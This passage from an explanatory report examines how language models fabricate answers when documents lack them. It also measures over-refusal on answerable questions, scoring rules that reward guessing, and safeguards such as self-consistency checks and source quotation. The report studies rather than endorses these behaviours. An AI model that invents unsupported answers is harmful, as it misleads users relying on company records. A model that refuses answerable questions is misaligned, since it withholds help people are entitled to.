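Amplifying either group moderately changed both error rates. The table gives the averages across the ten models, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them.

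| | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70.4% | 32.0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 58.2% | 21.0% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 80.3% | 41.5% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Amplification moved the criterion and left discernment almost unchanged. But the models' internal activity contained more information about when to abstain than their answers reflected. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to abstain, using the activity of these components as input. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preferences, and cut over-refusal from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components reached only about 69%, so the gain didn't come from the extra training alone.

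The components that push a model to answer also carry much of the information about whether it should. Removing them lowered the average AUROC by 0.17, which means the models' preferences separated answerable from unanswerable questions less well. Removing the components that promote abstention lowered it by only 0.03. The study therefore doesn't show a clear division between components for reading and components for refusing. The researchers also didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so they have no measure of reading ability to compare with abstention.

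A study of reasoning models gives more direct evidence that refusing can improve on its own. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. The models often answered these flawed problems anyway. Yet classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could usually tell which problems were flawed, with an accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of their reasoning. The researchers then monitored this activity and steered a model towards abstaining when the activity suggested that a problem had no solution. On the harder of two problem sets, abstention on flawed problems rose by 24 to 53 percentage points. Accuracy on the solvable problems fell by no more than 2.5 points, and rose slightly for one model.

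### Whether developers train it separately

Roig goes further and suggests that resistance to fabrication is "a separately trained capability". The GLM, MiniMax and Llama 3 models all read well, but the Llama 3 models fabricate often while the others have low fabrication rates. Roig infers that the developers of the models that fabricate less probably trained them specifically not to invent answers.

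That is plausible, but Roig ran no training experiment. Model families also differ in their training data, size and design, and any of these could affect fabrication. Fabrication rates also varied widely within families. At each model's best overall setting, they ranged from 1.88% to 17.56% among the GLM models and from 7.04% to 57.44% among the Qwen models. GLM 4.7 read slightly better than GLM 4.6 but fabricated more than twice as often. This supports the view that a model can be good at reading without being good at refusing, but it counts against a family-wide training method as the explanation.

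Updates to the same model line often improved both abilities. Between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, grounding accuracy rose from 88.19% to 97.22% and the fabrication rate fell from 28.87% to 6.35%. The later release of Qwen3 4B also read better than the original and fabricated less than half as often. General improvements in training would explain these changes just as well as training specifically against fabrication. Training can't explain why Nemotron 3 Super's fabrication rate fell sharply when Lewis switched reasoning on, because the model itself was the same.

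Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, ran training experiments, but on a different kind of decision. Their questions ask whether an action makes sense, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. In each of four models, they strengthened an internal signal linked to answering "yes", then trained a copy of the model to reproduce the resulting answers. The copies approved actions more readily, but their ability to tell good actions from bad ones did not change significantly. Training on the correct answers instead improved that ability, raising accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and also changed how readily the models approved actions. The improvement in telling good actions from bad ones didn't carry over reliably to other tests.

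Training can therefore change how often a model answers without improving its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model with a low fabrication rate may have learned to recognize missing answers, or only to abstain more often, and RIKER's published scores fit both explanations.

A researcher could test Roig's explanation directly by training three copies of one model, the first on extra reading questions, the second on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and the third on the same mixture with the labels shuffled. All three would then answer questions about newly generated documents. If the second copy's fabrication rate fell while its grounding accuracy and over-refusal rate stayed the same, the result would support Roig's explanation. If over-refusal rose as well, the training might only have made the model more cautious.

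## What the two scores together say about relying on a model

Some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B in Roig's larger study, are good at finding answers in a text but often invent them when the text has none. Users can trust a specific answer from such a model only to the extent that they already know the text contains one. For example, a user who isn't sure that Owen Pratt has a lease can't put much trust in the model's figure for his rent.

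### How many of the given answers are invented

A user sees a stream of answers and wants to know how many of them are invented. That depends on three quantities:

- *u* is the share of the user's questions that the documents can't answer.
- *F* is the fabrication rate.
- *A* is the share of answerable questions that get any answer, right or wrong.

Of all the questions asked, a share *uF* gets an invented answer, and a share (1 − *u*)*A* gets an answer to a question that has one. Therefore:

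invented share of given answers = *uF* ÷ (*uF* + (1 − *u*)*A*)

If 200 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the files, a fabrication rate of 49.5% means Llama invents 99 answers. If it also answers all 800 of the other questions, it gives 899 answers, 11% of which are invented. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *u* and for GLM 4.5 Air, which reads about as well as Llama.

| Questions with no answer (*u*) | Llama 3.1 70B (*F* = 49.5%) | GLM 4.5 Air (*F* = 3.37%) |
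|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 33% | 3.3% |

The bottom row also shows how much an answer reveals about the files. If the chance that Pratt has a lease starts at 50%, an answer from Llama that gives a specific rent raises it to 67%, while one from GLM 4.5 Air raises it to 97%.

The table assumes that the models never abstain on answerable questions (*A* = 1). Using Llama's grounding accuracy of 90.18%, the lowest that *A* could be, would raise the 11% only to 12%, so the assumption has little effect here.

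These figures exclude misreadings. If Llama answers everything, it gets about 10% of answerable questions wrong. With *u* at 5%, 1,000 questions would produce about 93 misreadings and 25 inventions, so about 12% of Llama's answers would be wrong, compared with 9% of GLM 4.5 Air's. Llama's inventions outnumber its misreadings only when more than about one question in six has no answer. A company whose staff rarely ask about information the documents don't contain should therefore worry more about grounding accuracy than about fabrication.

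The formula also assumes that the test probes resemble the unanswerable questions people ask. RIKER's probes are short questions about an absent name or clause. Real gaps can be harder to notice, for example when several documents discuss the right subject but leave out the fact the user needs.

### Gaps in company documents

In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), Miao, Sun and colleagues at China Mobile tested models on gaps of this kind. They took 491 real questions from the logs of companies' retrieval systems in China, in fields such as energy, medicine, law and finance, and paired them with retrieved documents to make 983 test cases. Experts checked that in 227 of these, the documents were on topic but didn't contain enough to answer the question. Each question also came with about eight instructions, covering areas such as format, tone and how to handle evidence.

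Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 13 models, refused to answer in 42.7% of the 227 cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused in 6.6%. Reasoning helped, as it did for most models in Lewis' RIKER tests. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering refused 18 percentage points more often than the version that doesn't. All the models date from 2025.

RIKER and *EnterpriseRAG* both tested DeepSeek-V3.1. Its lowest fabrication rate in RIKER was 6.35%, with 32,000 tokens of documents. In *EnterpriseRAG*, it refused only 18.9% of the time, a failure rate of 81.1%. If *u* is 20% and *A* is 1, under 2% of its answers would be invented at the first rate and 17% at the second.

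The 81.1% probably overstates how often answers were made up. An LLM judge determined which responses counted as refusals, and it was instructed to mark an answer from the model's own knowledge as a failure, even if the answer was true. The judge's labels matched the experts' on 87% of a sample. Still, the gap is so wide that a company can't safely use a published fabrication rate in the formula without checking how its own unanswerable questions compare with the test's.

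### How often real questions have no answer

A question can lack an answer because a file was never added, because the user has the wrong name, or because the search step missed the right passage. There is little evidence on how often this happens, and the available figures measure different things.

The lowest figures come from collections that seem to cover their users' questions well. Miao and colleagues found only 12 natural gaps among their real questions, or about 2.4%, and had to create the other 215. They had filtered the questions first, so the share in the raw logs may differ. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) collected one web document to answer each of 1,000 questions, but 18 of the documents did not contain the answer.

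Failed searches can add many more. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared seven ways of finding passages in a document, using 51 questions. Depending on the method, the model failed on 4 to 15 questions (8% to 29%) without ever receiving the evidence. An audit of live systems in *Re:CAP* (2026) found that the search missed at least one relevant topic on effectively all 200 questions. A missed topic often makes an answer incomplete rather than impossible, so this result isn't an estimate of *u*.

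The highest figure is from *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), which examined 322 real questions, many of them about class schedules and syllabuses. It couldn't match 157 of the questions, or 49%, to a single fixed web page. Some of those probably had answers spread over several pages or on a page that changes, so the share with no answer at all is likely lower.

If *u* is between 2% and 30%, the invented share of Llama's answers is between 1% and 18%. A company can narrow this range by drawing 200 questions at random from its own logs and having someone look for the answers. If 20 of the questions had no answer, *u* would be about 10%, give or take 4 points. *u* may be far above the average for some employees, such as one checking whether each former customer on a list ever signed a lease.

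### When the model that answers more is the better choice

If someone asks only about records known to exist, *u* and the invented share are both zero, whatever the fabrication rate. Abstentions then prevent no inventions and only lose answers. A study by do Rosario and colleagues measured how large that loss can be in three commercial products that search a customer's files before answering. They asked each of the 1,000 questions three times, including the 18 whose answers were missing. The over-refusal rates and the last row below are calculated from their results.

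| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Answered although the files had no answer | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Declined although the files had the answer | 2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Unsupported share of answers if *u* were 20% | 5% | 20% | 4% |

All three look equally reliable in the top row. Gemini almost never declined to answer unanswerable questions, but this hardly affects its accuracy because fewer than 2% of the questions lacked an answer. Gemini answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 86.6% for CustomGPT.ai, so a user with known records would get about ten more correct answers per hundred from Gemini.

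Which product is better depends on *u* and on how much harm an unsupported answer does. If it does as much harm as a correct answer does good, Gemini is better than CustomGPT.ai as long as fewer than about one question in ten has no answer. If it does four times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 3%. Limiting unsupported answers doesn't always mean losing as many correct ones as CustomGPT.ai does. OpenAI's product gives unsupported answers at a similar rate and loses far fewer correct ones.

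The study has weaknesses. Its authors work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 missing answers are too few to tell the two lower rates apart. The questions were about public facts, and 45 of the 74 unsupported answers were true, presumably because the models had learned those facts in training, which they could not have done with a private fact like Owen Pratt's rent.

A user who checks every answer might also prefer the model that answers more readily, since they lose only the time it takes to reject a wrong suggestion. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) studied a system that helps operators of industrial machinery and found that nearly half of the replies were still useful when the right procedure was missing from the files. General engineering knowledge can supply a sensible first step, and the operator can see whether it works. But when the questions were vague and the system had no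 context, 72% of the replies were wrong and another 20% were incomplete.

Checking takes more work for leases, and the answers that most need checking can take the longest. A reader can confirm Calder's rent from one document, but may have to read all 369 to establish that none gives a rent for Pratt, unless the model names a source that turns out not to contain the figure.

### Why models may learn to guess

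Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), mainly OpenAI researchers, argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests of language models reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so they may end up favouring models that guess.

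An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. The incentive to guess remains when a model can search, because a wrong guess still loses no points if the search fails. For a question about Pratt, inventing a rent and answering "I don't know" both earn zero. A model that can't reliably tell Pratt's case from Calder's therefore scores best by always naming a figure.

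Human feedback may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Neither argument establishes why Llama 3.1 70B in particular fabricates so often, and developers facing similar tests have produced models with very different fabrication rates.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the tester uses:

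penalty for a wrong answer = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 by mistake.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain and score zero. With a 90% chance, it would average 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points and should answer.

If the two models from Roig's study are given 100 questions, 20 of them probes, and answer every answerable one, Llama 3.1 70B gets about 72 right and GLM 4.5 Air about 73. The penalty of 3 points for each wrong or invented answer lowers Llama's score to about 19 and GLM's to about 51.

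*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) raises the objection that penalizing wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain but not the ability to judge whether it is likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues' own results illustrate this. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions without documents. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

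Small models may not respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding mostly to the wording, so a tester who saw only the 91% could wrongly attribute the abstentions to the penalty.

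The approach also faces practical objections. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) warns that if the answer key is wrong, a model loses points for rightly abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Developers can build the penalty into training instead, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives the model a single threshold, which may suit a law firm but not a help desk. Such training can work, at least on the tests used so far. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

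### What safeguards cost

A company that can't retrain its model can add checks around it. Kalai and colleagues measured one that needs no access to the model's internals. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
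|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed about four wrong answers for every correct one it lost with GPT-5, but only about two with Gemini 3 Pro. It also requires three calls to the model instead of one. These questions came without documents, and the check may work less well on some gaps in files. The model might well give different figures for Pratt's rent if asked twice, but if it takes Calder's pet deposit from a neighbouring lease, it could easily make the same mistake both times.

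Companies can also require the model to quote its source and use a program to confirm that the quoted words exist. This would expose an invented clause, but not a real clause from the wrong lease. The measured benefit is modest so far. Miao and colleagues compared cases that included instructions on handling evidence, such as quoting the source or reporting gaps, with cases that had none. Refusals rose significantly in only 2 of the 13 models. The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random or test quotation separately, so a strict requirement enforced by a program might do better. Instructions alone can fail almost completely. Do Rosario and colleagues told Gemini to rely on the files and gave it wording for declining, but it still answered 98.1% of the time when the files had no answer. In an earlier study, the warning "Don't make it up" helped some models but led GPT-5 mini to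 give many fewer correct answers on long texts.

Another option is to search the documents for the name before the model answers and tell the user if none of them contains it. This would catch missing names but not missing clauses, and it would block questions with misspelled names unless it suggested close matches.

The closest measured evidence comes from *Beyond Top-K*. One system, which searched for literal text in the document, answered none of the five unanswerable questions and never abstained on an answerable one. Another, which let the model direct its own search, also answered none of the five but wrongly abstained on eight answerable questions. Five questions are too few to rely on, because even a system with a true fabrication rate of 45% would have about a 5% chance of fabricating nothing on them.

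Before adopting any safeguard, a company can test whether the answers it blocks are actually wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a test in which the model must give its best guess after each abstention. The safeguard is catching errors if most of these guesses are wrong, but it is mainly withholding good answers if most are right. Every guess on a probe question is unsupported, so the tester should run this check on answerable questions and report the fabrication rate separately.
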